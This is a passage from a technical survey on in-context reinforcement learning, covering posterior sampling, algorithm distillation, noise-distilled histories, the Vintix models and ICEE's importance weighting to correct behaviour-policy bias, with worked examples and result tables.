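Sampling an action from the model's ideal prediction is equivalent to drawing one task from $P(z \mid D)$ and taking the best action for that task. This is posterior sampling, called Thompson sampling in bandit problems. It explores because it sometimes draws tasks in which a little-tried action is best, and does so less often as evidence accumulates. Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence for a model that fits its training distribution exactly and has compliant contexts.

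For tasks with several steps, the theorem requires a slightly different model. Posterior sampling keeps the same imagined task for a whole episode. A robot that drew a new task at every step might turn back and forth between two possible goals. The modified model therefore also receives the states and actions of the current episode, and training treats those actions as optimal for the task. After a first move to the right, the model assigns more probability to tasks with a goal on the right, so the robot keeps going. The same inference causes delusions in the two-box problem, but here it helps the robot explore consistently. Lee and colleagues describe the simpler model in their experiments as an approximation to this one.

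### What supervised pretraining imitates

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove a theorem that covers both optimal labels and recorded ones. A context algorithm $\mathrm{Alg}_0$ collects the trajectories, and a labelling algorithm $\mathrm{Alg}_E$ supplies the actions that the model must predict. The labelling algorithm may use information that the model lacks, such as the identity of the task or the rest of the trajectory. The trained model imitates its average choice, given what the model can see:

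$$\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(a \mid D_{t-1},s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Alg}_E(a \mid D_T,z) \,\big|\, D_{t-1},s_t\big]$$

If the labels are the recorded actions, this average is the context algorithm itself. Lin and colleagues conclude that the trained model cannot be expected to perform well when the context algorithm performs poorly, however many trajectories there are. If the labels are instead optimal actions, the average is Thompson sampling, even when the context algorithm is poor.

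A poor context algorithm still has a cost. Suppose there are $n$ training trajectories of $T$ steps, with rewards between −1 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total reward of the trained model differs from that of $\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E$ by at most a constant times

$$T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the model class, and $\varepsilon$ measures how closely the best model in that class can match $\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E$. The factor $\mathcal{R}$ is the penalty for mismatch between the two algorithms:

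$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(a_t \mid D_{t-1},s_t)}{\mathrm{Alg}_0(a_t \mid D_{t-1},s_t)}\right]$$

It equals 1 when the algorithms are the same. Otherwise it exceeds 1, because the model trains on histories from the context algorithm but must act on histories it produces itself.

The penalty can grow very quickly. Suppose $\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E$ always takes one action and the context algorithm picks uniformly among five. Each step multiplies $\mathcal{R}$ by five, so after 20 steps it is about $10^{14}$. Keeping the first term of the bound constant would take $10^{14}$ times as many trajectories, and more data would not reduce the second term. If the context algorithm never takes an action that $\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E$ takes, the penalty is infinite and there is no guarantee. But these are worst-case figures.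 Lee and colleagues trained on random contexts in the dark room, and their model still learned new tasks quickly from data it collected itself.

### Testing the link to posterior sampling

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (October 2026), Chen, Du and colleagues used three kinds of bandit problem to test whether trained models have two properties that any posterior sampler must have.

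In these problems, the order of the pulls carries no information about the arms. When rewards are normally distributed with known variance, only each arm's number of pulls and total reward matter. Sorting the history, or replacing its rewards with others that have the same total for each arm, should therefore leave a posterior sampler's action probabilities unchanged. Chen and colleagues tested this on 5,000 tasks in each setting, and the decision-pretrained transformer's average action probabilities changed significantly in every test. A network built to ignore order automatically passed the sorting test but failed the reward-replacement test. These tests can detect very small differences, and histories sorted by reward are unlike anything in the training data, so the failures do not show that the model departs far from posterior sampling in normal use.

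The other property is that if a posterior sampler simulates more pulls and rewards, its average action probabilities afterwards should equal its present ones. Testing this requires a model that predicts rewards as well as actions, so Chen and colleagues trained two variants. One predicts the best action and that action's reward, and it failed every test. But an exact posterior sampler could fail this version too. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5, and another is equally likely to pay 0 every time or 1 every time. The second arm is best only if it pays 1, so the simulated data would always show it paying 1, which would raise the later probability of choosing it.

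The other variant avoids this difficulty by predicting the next action and reward in histories produced by Thompson sampling. It failed 78 of 80 tests but performed almost as well as Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed rewards, so making good decisions does not show that a model is a posterior sampler. The proof that the context policy drops out also assumes an exact fit, so a trained model may still depend somewhat on how its contexts were collected. Chen and colleagues did not measure that dependence.

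### Where optimal labels come from

Optimal labels require knowing the best action in every query state of every training task, so someone must already have solved those tasks, which is trivial in the dark room. Lee and colleagues also tried labels from agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With contexts from the same agents' training, the resulting model performed about as well as one with optimal labels. Using PPO labels removes the need to know the best actions in advance, but training the agents took 1,000 episodes of interaction in each of 80 training tasks, and a hospital could not experiment on its patients in this way.

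Lin and colleagues analyse a third kind of label, an estimate of the best action based on the whole recorded trajectory. Later steps may reveal where the goal is, for example, and so show which earlier move would have been best. With these labels, their guarantee has an extra error term that depends on how far the distribution of estimated labels is from the true posterior distribution of the best action given the same trajectory. If the trajectory leaves several actions equally plausible, the labels should be spread evenly among them. An estimator that instead favours the action the behaviour policy took most often puts that policy's bias back into the training target.

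## Learning to improve by copying a learning process

Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a record of a program learning to solve its tasks, including its failures. It does not need optimal labels.

### Recording a learner

Laskin and colleagues run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (the source) from scratch on each of many tasks and save its episodes in order. They then train a transformer to predict the source's next action from the current episode and several earlier ones. On a new task, the model is given no target return. It starts with an empty context, fills it with its own steps, and drops the oldest steps once the context is full.

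Copying a learning process is still behaviour cloning, but the behaviour policy improves over the course of the record. Suppose the source makes the right move 20% of the time in its first episode and 90% of the time in its 200th, with steady progress in between. A clone given only the current state learns the average, about 55%. A clone also given the last four episodes can estimate how far the source had progressed. Its best prediction is slightly better play than in those episodes, because the next episode comes later in training. When the clone acts on its predictions, the episodes in its context improve, and so do its next predictions. Poor early episodes are useful because they show what a learner does after them. On a new task, though, the clone has to use the rewards to identify which moves are better.

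This works only if the context is long enough. Laskin and colleagues saw the first signs of improvement when the context held about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025), which compares the method with value-based training, also describes it as crucial that the training segments span several episodes.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) derive in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* that a perfect copy, like any clone of pooled data, averages the recorded behaviour over the tasks that the history could have come from. The source learns about the task only through its own history, so if the model is given all of that history, knowing the task would not improve its prediction. The perfect copy is then the source algorithm with all its inefficiencies. A copy that learns faster than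 its source must therefore differ from the perfect copy. In the original experiments, it differed because the records left out part of the source's experience.

### The original experiments

Laskin and colleagues compared algorithm distillation with a model of the same design trained only on expert episodes. Their rough upper limit was RL², an in-context learner trained by trial and error for a billion steps of interaction. Besides the grid worlds, they used a bandit problem with ten arms and 100 pulls, and Watermaze, a three-dimensional arena where the agent sees only a small colour image and must find a hidden platform within 50 steps.

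| Environment | Source algorithm | Copy of the learning histories | Copy of expert episodes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-armed bandit | UCB, which favours arms that have paid well or that it has seldom tried | Nearly as good as UCB | Better than guessing on familiar tasks, poor on unfamiliar ones |
| Dark Room, both versions | A3C, with 100 actors in parallel | Matched RL² | Flat or declining |
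| Dark Key-to-Door | A3C, with 100 actors in parallel | Matched RL² | Slight improvement |
| Watermaze | DQN, with 16 actors in parallel | Within 13% of RL² | Flat or declining |

The expert-only model had the same long context, so context length cannot explain the difference. An expert that already knows the goal's location doesn't search for it, so a model trained on its episodes has no examples of searching to copy. Laskin and colleagues attribute the expert-only model's slight improvement in Key-to-Door to luck, because episodes start in random cells, some of them near the key.

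They also filled the context in advance with episodes from different stages of the source's training, from nearly random to nearly expert. The expert-only model kept performing at about the level of the episodes it was given. The model trained on learning histories improved on all of them until it was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when the episodes were better. That pattern fits a model that estimates how advanced the learner in its context is and continues improving from there.

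### Why the copy learned in fewer episodes

The copy needed far fewer episodes than its source in both the grid worlds and Watermaze. Much of this gain came from the source's parallel actors. When 100 copies of an agent share one network, each benefits from what the other 99 discover. Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's episodes separately, so a single history shows one agent improving at a rate that required the experience of all 100.

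To check that the effect did not depend on parallel actors, they trained A3C with a single actor on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each. They kept every tenth episode and trained the transformer on these 200-episode histories. The copy again learned much faster than the source. In the earlier example, the source improves by 0.35 percentage points per episode, so the best prediction for the next episode is about 0.9 points above the average of the last four. If only every tenth episode is kept, the gap grows to nearly nine points, and the copy learns to improve in larger steps.

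Skipping episodes works when the source is slow to use the information it has gathered. In the dark room, one reward is enough to reveal the goal, but a network that learns by small updates may need many more episodes before it goes there reliably. If the source needed all 2,000 episodes to gather its information, a copy trained on a tenth of them would have to guess. The information in the skipped episodes would be hidden from the copy, like the expert's knowledge in the two-box problem, and the copy could treat its own moves as evidence of something the source had learned.

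Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, kept one episode in four, eight or ten, depending on the task. Skipping too many episodes made in-context learning unstable, while skipping too few increased the compute needed for training and could slow the copied learning process.

### How much learning the curves show

Some AI safety researchers took the 2022 paper as evidence that a transformer had learned a general reinforcement learning algorithm and was running it on its input. Others pointed out that a much simpler rule would produce similar learning curves. The 81 Dark Room tasks differ only in which cell is the goal, and a single reward is enough to identify it. A model could do well by returning to the last cell that gave a reward and otherwise wandering, while acting less competently when the behaviour in its context looked like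 a beginner's.

The same account explains why the expert-only model failed. Every episode in its training data succeeded, so the data contained no examples of changing behaviour after an episode without reward, and the model could keep walking to the same wrong cell.

Some of the results are harder to explain this way. In the bandit problem, the rewards favoured odd-numbered arms in 95% of training tasks and even-numbered arms in 95% of test tasks. The copy adapted, while RL² did worse. The copy had evidently learned more than which arms tend to give rewards, although repeating whichever choice had been rewarded would probably be enough to adapt. In Watermaze, the possible goals form a continuous space, and returning to one means navigating by the coloured walls. But none of the experiments tests whether a model trained on one kind of task can learn another.

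Training on more tasks helped even when the tasks were all of one kind. In Key-to-Door, models trained on up to 18 tasks showed no in-context learning on new ones, models trained on 37 to 151 showed a little, and the best models had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that average improvement on unseen tasks does not show whether a model can recover when the task changes partway through and its earlier experience becomes misleading.

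Even the narrower reading is a positive result on behaviour-policy bias, because a model that has learned only to return to the rewarded cell still does much better than the episodes in its context. The dispute matters more for how widely the method will work, since that rule is useless in a task with no such cell.

### What the copy inherits

Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, argue that a model trained to copy a learning algorithm also inherits its slowness. Many reinforcement learning algorithms limit how much a policy can change in one update, so the algorithm being copied repeats poor actions for some time after it has seen a better one, and a model that copies it faithfully does the same.

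Son and colleagues train the transformer to predict rewards, next observations and returns-to-go as well as actions. Before each move, the transformer uses these predictions to simulate the consequences of several actions, and the one with the highest predicted return is chosen. The environment's rules don't depend on how slowly the source learned, so the predicted rewards and observations need not reflect its slowness. The returns-to-go do reflect it, because they record the rewards the source received afterwards with the policy it had at the time.

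On five simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, planning raised the average success rate of algorithm distillation from 82% to 84%. With planning, a hierarchical variant, which predicts high-level decisions before individual actions, improved from 92% to 97%. In these tasks the program drew its ten candidate actions from the copied policy, so it could seldom consider actions that the source rarely took. In the grid worlds, where planning helped consistently, it could consider all five moves at every step.

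The choice of source algorithm made a much bigger difference. Those results used PPO. When Son and colleagues used SAC, another standard algorithm, the hierarchical variant averaged 34% without planning and 36% with it. On the hardest task, inserting a peg, success without planning fell from 76% with PPO to 1% with SAC. They had not tuned SAC for these tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two algorithms in general. But it does show that a model trained to copy poor learning histories can perform very badly, and that planning then helps little.

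A model that copies a learning algorithm may also copy its instability. Beaussant and Mounsif found that PPO improved steadily but slowly, so its histories were long and took more compute to train on. SAC and a related algorithm, DroQ, needed fewer steps, but their performance sometimes dropped sharply and at random. Beaussant and Mounsif expected that a copy might reproduce these drops, so they weighed stability against history length when choosing the source algorithm for each environment. They did not measure how much of the instability the copy reproduced.

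The source's final performance also limits the copy. In the original experiments, the source ended slightly ahead, though it needed a separate network for each task while the copy used one for all of them. In Beaussant and Mounsif's four continuous-control tasks, the copy came close to the source's final level on the simplest, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a hidden target, but fell further short on the other three. They had replaced the transformer with Mamba, a network that processes long sequences with less computation. Longer contexts generally helped on the harder tasks. On one task, where a simulated cheetah must run at an unknown speed, only a model whose context covered the entire thinned history learned effectively.

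Ma and colleagues pursue the same goal with a second transformer that compresses old experience into a fixed number of vectors. They tested it on a bandit problem in which a stretch of random pulls with no reward separates two sets of 50 informative pulls. A model trained to copy the UCB algorithm with a short context lost the information from the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. The model with compressed memory retained the relevant information, even when the interruption was four times as long as in training, and did about as well as UCB.

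Better memory helps a model copy its source agents more faithfully but does not improve the agents themselves. In Key-to-Door, both ordinary algorithm distillation and the version with compressed memory scored below two methods that had extra information, including the decision-pretrained transformer, which had optimal labels. Ma and colleagues attribute the low scores to the poor performance of the PPO agents that both versions copied.

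### Artificial histories

Training a reinforcement learning algorithm thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2024) generates histories without any learning. A finished policy for each task chooses a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, which starts at 1, so that every action is random, and falls a little after each step until the policy acts without noise. The resulting histories resemble those of a learner, and the transformer trains on them as before.

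In the grid worlds, the finished policies were programs that knew where the goal was. Models trained on these histories learned to find new goals in Dark Room and Key-to-Door, and a similar model succeeded in Watermaze. So the improvement in the training histories does not have to come from real learning. But the demonstrator again knows something the history may not show, which is the condition for self-delusion. The noise reduces that risk early on, because nearly random moves are weak evidence of where the goal is.

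Zisman and colleagues then stopped reducing the noise early, so that even the best behaviour in the data was noisy. The final policies in the data reached about 40% of the best possible return in Dark Room and 50% in the other two environments. Models trained on this data raised the average return from 6.36 to 14.08 in Dark Room, from 1.0 to 1.74 in Key-to-Door and from 0.52 to 0.92 in Watermaze. In each environment, the higher figure is nearly nine tenths of the optimum implied by those percentages. Plain behaviour cloning did not generalise to the new tasks.

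These are impressive gains over a weak demonstrator, but its weakness was the easiest kind to correct. Its mistakes were random, and a model can remove much of that noise by favouring its most probable action. By contrast, the left-biased robot's artificial histories would start with random moves and end with 80% of moves to the left, so a model that copied them would learn to move left more often as it gained experience.

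There is also a minimum quality below which the method stops working. Using Key-to-Door, Zisman and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed and changed only the final policy:

| Final policy, as a share of the best possible return | Result for the copy |
|---|---|
| 50% | Clearly better than the final policy |
| 30%, an average return of about 0.6 | Somewhat better, but the copy had trouble finding the door |
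| 15%, an average return of about 0.3 | Failed to learn effectively |

Finding the key and opening the door each earn 1, so a policy that averages 0.3 almost never opens the door. Zisman and colleagues suggest that the data must contain many successes at each part of the task. If they are right, artificial histories have the same weakness as return-conditioned models, because noise alone will not produce a sequence of actions that the demonstrator rarely completes.

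The speed of the fade matters too. With a policy at the 50% level and the same total amount of data, 2,000 episodes per task worked best. At 200 episodes, the histories settled into the final policy before showing much exploration. At 4,000 or 10,000, the improvement from one episode to the next was probably too small for the model to detect within its context. (Other researchers filter real learning histories to make the improvement clearer.)

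### Vintix and its successor

Grid worlds left open whether any of this would work at scale. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, trained a model with 300 million parameters on artificial histories from 87 tasks, including robot locomotion, manipulation with one arm or two hands, and the control of simulated industrial machinery. These tasks have continuous actions, so instead of switching between random and skilled actions they blended them:

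$$a = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_D(s) + \varepsilon u$$

where $\pi_D$ is the demonstrator's policy and $u$ is a random action. A straight-line fade often made performance jump suddenly from random to expert, so they had to tune the schedule for some tasks.

Starting with an empty context, Vintix improved over successive episodes on its training tasks until it nearly matched the demonstrators. On two sets of tasks, it outperformed two earlier models trained on expert demonstrations, though its scores used whichever number of episodes worked best for each task. It also adapted, more slowly, to changes it had not seen in training, such as gravity 10% stronger or weaker.

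The model mostly failed at entirely new tasks. It reached 47% of the demonstrator's score at unlocking a door and 31% at opening one inwards, but was no better than random at picking an object from a bin and worse than random at handling a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the model cannot yet handle significantly new tasks, and they leave improvement beyond the demonstrators to future work. These results are roughly what the sceptical reading of the 2022 experiments would predict, although 87 tasks may be too few.

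The successor, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), kept the fading-noise data as context but trained the model to predict the demonstrator's own action in each state, as the decision-pretrained transformer does. It also randomly shuffled the context, so the model could no longer follow the order in which performance improved. The model therefore identifies the task from mixed experience and acts as the demonstrator would, without imitating a learner's poor early performance. On training tasks in four of the ten domains, it performed nearly as well as the demonstrators from its first episode.

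The model was tested on 46 held-out tasks. Given 2,500 steps of demonstrations from each, it matched the demonstrators in simulated driving and in a set of standard control problems, and reached 92% and 78% of their scores in two kinds of building energy management. Its normalised return was 63% higher than the original Vintix's on new Meta-World tasks, 17% higher on two-handed manipulation and 4% higher on altered locomotion tasks. These gains cannot be attributed to the new training target alone, because the model was also three times as large as the original, was trained on over three times as much data, from 209 tasks, and used an output layer that can represent several distinct good actions.

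The demonstrators still supply the labels, so their consistent mistakes remain in the training target. Without demonstrations in its context, the model did about as well in eight of the ten domains but did worse on new Meta-World and two-handed tasks. Polubarov and colleagues take this as a sign that such models are good at exploiting the information in their context but still limited at exploring to gather more.

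## How the bias suppresses exploration in a new task, and the effect of dividing it out

A model in a new task has to try some actions before it can predict their value. Because of behaviour-policy bias, a model trained to predict recorded actions seldom tries those the behaviour policy seldom took, so evidence that such an action is good rarely enters the context.

Suppose the goal is three columns to the right of the centre of a 9 by 9 dark room, and each episode starts at the centre and lasts 20 steps. A robot that picks among the five moves at random gets that far right in about 30% of episodes. The left-biased robot, which moves left 80% of the time and makes each other move 5% of the time, gets there in fewer than one episode in 4,000. A clone of it would fill its context with unrewarded episodes. Those failures rule out some cells on the left, which makes a goal on the right more likely,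 but that evidence has to outweigh a 16-to-1 preference for moving left.

### An untried action stays untried

A family of one-step tasks with two actions shows the mechanism more exactly. The familiar action gives a reward of 1 half the time in every task. The unfamiliar action always gives a reward of 1 in half of the tasks and always gives 0 in the others. Trying the unfamiliar action once yields the same average reward as the familiar one, and the result shows which action to take from then on. The behaviour policy takes the unfamiliar action 10% of the time in every task, regardless of earlier results.

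A model trained on this record receives the history of the present task and a target return of 1. Dai and colleagues derive a formula in which the model takes each action in proportion to the behaviour policy's frequency for that action multiplied by the action's probability of reward, given the history. The table compares this model with one that uses only the probability of reward.

| History of the unfamiliar action | Chance of taking it next, with the bias | Chance of taking it next, without the bias |
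|---|---|---|
| Never tried | 10% | 50% |
| Tried once, and it paid | 18% | 67% |
| Tried once, and it did not pay | 0% | 0% |

The results of the familiar action give no information about the unfamiliar one, so the biased model's chance of trying the unfamiliar action stays at 10% however long the history grows. After 20 attempts, the model still has a 12% chance of never having tried it. If the behaviour policy took the unfamiliar action only 1% of the time, that chance would be 82%. The bias also makes the model less likely to repeat the unfamiliar action after it earns a reward. In the 1% case, the model repeats it only 2% of the time.

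Language models can show a similar bias towards actions that appear often in their context. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma2 models histories of a ten-armed bandit in which one arm appeared up to 100 extra times. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when it paid badly. The model with 27 billion did so only 14% of the time, but it still explored poorly because it settled on the best arm it had tried so far. Further training by reinforcement learning cut the smaller model's copying from 70% to 35% when the arm had up to ten repetitions, but copying remained common after many repetitions. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, offered DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 two arms that paid equally often. With the least random sampling, each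 model chose one arm at least 80% of the time in at least nine runs out of ten. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that language models also imitate their own earlier responses in longer tasks. Regularly clearing most of the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score over eight tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the copying in small models may come from supervised pretraining or from limited ability, so it is at most a partial parallel to the bias in models trained on recorded actions.

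### Replacing the behaviour policy with a uniform one

Dai and colleagues call their method in-context exploration-exploitation, or ICEE. Exploration means gathering information about uncertain actions, and exploitation means using information already in the history. ICEE is a return-conditioned transformer whose input covers many episodes of one task. The episodes can come from any mixture of policies in any order, so they do not have to be learning histories.

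With the ordinary loss, this model would learn the biased distribution. Dai and colleagues want it to learn instead the distribution it would have learned if every action had been equally common:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s,g,h) \;=\; \frac{U(a)\,P(g \mid s,a,h)}{\sum_{a'} U(a')\,P(g \mid s,a',h)}$$

Here $U(a)$ is the uniform policy, which gives each of five moves a probability of 0.2, $g$ is the requested return and $h$ is the history. The recorded data do not follow this distribution, so training has to compensate by counting some records more heavily than others. Each recorded action gets an importance weight, which is its probability under the uniform policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy:

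$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \;=\; -\sum_t \frac{U(a_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t,g_t,h_t)$$

An action and a return occur together in the data with probability $\beta(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s,a,h)$. Multiplying by the weight cancels $\beta$ and leaves $U(a)\,P(g \mid s,a,h)$, which is the numerator of the target. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the weighted loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the target distribution.

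In the earlier two-action example, action A succeeds 90% of the time and B 10%, but the behaviour policy takes A only 10% of the time. The weights are $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for A and $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ for B. Of the 180 successful attempts in the record, the 90 that took A count as 450 and the 90 that took B count as 50. The model then chooses A 90% of the time instead of 50%, and its average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

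With the correction, the reward is 0.82 regardless of the behaviour policy. Ordinary conditioning on success would earn 0.17 if the behaviour policy took A 1% of the time, and 0.89 if it took A 90% of the time. The correction would bring both to 0.82, raising the first and lowering the second.

The corrected model falls short of 0.9 because it samples actions in proportion to their success rates, so it still takes B 10% of the time. In the family of tasks with an unfamiliar action, it returns to that action only 67% of the time after the action succeeds, whereas posterior sampling would take it every time.

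The weights contain no information about which actions are good, so all of that information has to come from the return labels. Plain behaviour cloning with these weights would produce a model that chooses uniformly at random, with an average reward of 0.5 in the two-action example.

### Asking each episode to beat all earlier ones

A return-to-go covers one episode, and a weak behaviour policy seldom produces the return that a good policy would get. ICEE therefore adds a second label, which compares each episode with the ones before it:

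$$\tilde c_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if episode } k \text{ has a higher return than every earlier episode}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At test time the program always sets this label to 1, which requests a new record in every episode. Dai and colleagues compare this to a bandit problem in which each arm is a whole policy and its reward is the return of an episode. Requesting a record is like drawing a policy according to its chance of beating every return so far.

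The advantage of this label is that even a poor demonstrator sets records. If the episodes in a sequence are independent and equally good on average, the $k$th has at most a $1/k$ chance of being the best so far. A sequence of 50 therefore contains up to about 4.5 records on average, counting the first episode, and most of them can be far from optimal. The model can learn from them what tends to produce an improvement at each level of performance. But once the robot has achieved the best possible return, no later episode can beat it, so a request for a new record matches nothing in the training data. The network then has to extrapolate, although the experiments do not show a collapse at that point.

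ICEE also uses an ordinary return-to-go within each episode, since this distinguishes a move that leads towards the goal from one that leads away. The user does not choose its value. A second network, trained alongside the first, predicts a probability $p(c)$ for each possible return $c$ given the state and history, and the program draws the target from a distribution tilted towards high returns:

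$$q(c) \;\propto\; p(c)\left(\frac{c-c_{\min}}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

The setting $\kappa$ controls the tilt. At $\kappa=2$, the tilt multiplies the predicted probability of the highest return by four times as much as that of a return halfway up the range. When an episode ends, the program computes the true labels and writes them into the history, so that the history resembles the training data.

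### Results in the ordinary dark rooms

Dai and colleagues used three 9 by 9 grid worlds: Dark Room, a harder version that gives a reward only once per episode, and Dark Key-to-Door. The behaviour policy had access to the goal's location. At each step it moved towards the goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise made a move that brought it no closer. Each episode had its own $\varepsilon$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so good and bad episodes came in no particular order. Each training sequence contained 50 episodes, or 20 in Key-to-Door.

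They trained algorithm distillation on the same data, both with the episodes in their original order and with the episodes sorted from the highest $\varepsilon$ to the lowest to imitate a learner's progress. They also trained a decision transformer on single episodes. The table shows average returns over 100 new tasks.

| | Dark Room, episode 10 | Episode 30 | Episode 50 | Key-to-Door, episode 20 |
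|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 5.13 | 5.13 | 5.13 | 1.10 |
| Decision transformer, one episode | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 0.34 |
| Algorithm distillation, unsorted | 3.74 | 4.51 | 4.03 | 0.94 |
| Algorithm distillation, sorted | 0.05 | 3.83 | 12.48 | 1.77 |
| ICEE | 8.15 | 12.37 | 13.61 | 1.84 |

A robot given the goal's location from the start would average about 16 in Dark Room, so ICEE came reasonably close. By the tenth episode it had overtaken the behaviour policy, even though that policy had access to the goal's location. The average entropy of ICEE's actions, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices, kept falling over successive episodes, as expected if the model searches widely at first and narrows its choices once it has found the goal.

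Algorithm distillation on unsorted data behaved as expected of a clone, ending slightly below the behaviour policy, within statistical uncertainty, and showing no steady improvement. The method was designed for learning histories, so this result shows how much it depends on improvement in its data. It does not show that ICEE would beat algorithm distillation on learning histories.

Sorting restored the improvement, and the last episodes were almost as good as those of ICEE. However, the model followed the schedule of improvement in its training data, whereas ICEE improved as it gathered information. In a sorted sequence, the tenth episode typically has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.8, so four moves in five bring the robot no closer to the goal. The model copied this behaviour too, and its average return of 0.05 was far below even that of the unsorted version.

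The results in the harder Dark Room were similar. ICEE reached an average of 0.79 by the last episode, sorted distillation 0.75, the behaviour policy 0.51 and unsorted distillation 0.43.

Dai and colleagues also trained ICEE without the importance weights, and it performed about as well as the weighted version in all three environments. They explain that the behaviour policy had no clear preference for particular moves, since the goal could be in any direction. The gains in the table must therefore come mainly from the return labels and the long history rather than from dividing out the behaviour policy.

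### A behaviour policy that goes left

To test the weights themselves, Dai and colleagues built a version of Dark Room in which the behaviour policy moved left with probability 2/3 at each step and otherwise acted as before. A recorded move to the left therefore has an importance weight of at most 0.3, while an action that the policy took 4% of the time has a weight of 5. The goals could be anywhere in the room during training, but in the test they were all in the right-hand part.

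Here ICEE did much better with the weights than without them. Sorted algorithm distillation, which had nearly matched ICEE in the ordinary room, failed. Its most skilled examples still went left two thirds of the time, so the improvement it copied did not lead to the right-hand side of the room. Dai and colleagues credit the weights with keeping the model's choice of actions uncertain enough for it to explore that side.

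This is the most direct evidence that behaviour-policy bias suppresses exploration and that dividing it out helps, because the two versions of ICEE differ only in the weights. But the test was small, with one room and one artificial bias, and the corrected model performed poorly. Dai and colleagues report the result only in a plot whose return axis ends at 5, whereas ICEE reached 13.61 in the ordinary room.

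A shortage of successful examples may explain much of that gap. Even with $\varepsilon$ at zero, the behaviour policy moved left twice as often as right when the goal was directly to its right. It would reach a goal three cells away in about one episode in eight, and less often with a higher $\varepsilon$. Weights can make the few successful episodes count for more, but they cannot add examples of a robot going straight to a goal on the right and staying there.

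### Searching for the lowest point of a function

The weights also helped in Bayesian optimisation, the problem of finding the lowest value of an unknown function in as few evaluations as possible. The standard approach fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the function's value at each untried point and the uncertainty of that estimate. A rule such as expected improvement then picks the point with the largest average gain over the best value so far.

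Dai and colleagues gave ICEE the same task with 1,024 candidate points per function. Each evaluation counts as an episode, so the only label is whether the new value beats all earlier ones. They generated training functions at random and collected points with a program that needed little compute, had access to the function values and favoured low ones. They tested the model on 16 standard two-dimensional functions, with five trials on each.

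ICEE found low values in about as few evaluations as the Gaussian process method with expected improvement, and it was roughly ten times faster because it did not fit a new model at each step. Both were noticeably better than ICEE without the weights and much better than random search.

The model was less efficient without the weights even though the behaviour policy favoured good points, so a bias can harm exploration without favouring bad actions. The behaviour policy had access to the function's values, but the model did not. With the weights, the ideal model picks each point in proportion to its chance of setting a new record. Without them, it multiplies that chance by the behaviour policy's preference for low values, which probably concentrates the search on regions that already look promising.

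### What the correction needs from the data

Calculating the weight requires the probability that the behaviour policy gave to each recorded action. Dai and colleagues wrote the behaviour policies themselves, so they could calculate this probability exactly. A hospital's records contain the treatment a physician chose, but not the probability of that choice. One could first train a plain clone and use its probabilities, but they are least reliable for rare actions, where small errors matter most. If the clone gives a probability of 0.5% to an action that the physician takes 1% of the time, the weight is twice what it should be.

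Even with exact probabilities, rare actions make training unstable. Suppose a demonstrator has a good action that succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one that succeeds 10% of the time, and takes the bad one in 1% of attempts. In about one in ten records of 100 attempts, the bad action will succeed at least once. A single such success has a weight of 50, while the good action's successes have a combined weight of about 45. A model that fits this record would choose the bad action more than half the time, compared with about 1% without the weights. Capping the weights reduces this problem but restores some of the bias.

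The weights can vary widely. In the Bayesian optimisation data, they ranged from about 0.1 for the best point to about 2,200 for the worst when the preference for low values was strongest. The method still worked, perhaps because the training program could keep generating new functions. An offline dataset has a fixed size, so one unusual record can keep influencing the model throughout training.

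When the dataset is fixed, the weights also may not have a lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on weighted classification problems. The weights affected the networks early on, but the effect faded with further training whenever a network could separate the training examples perfectly. Some standard training techniques restored part of the effect but didn't make it easy to control. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of the fading. When a network can already give almost all its probability to the right label for every example, there is little left to trade off between examples. The same could happen in sequence models, because a long history makes nearly every training input unique and a large network can memorise the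 action that followed it. ICEE probably avoided the problem by drawing new tasks for every training batch, which isn't possible in offline training on a fixed record.

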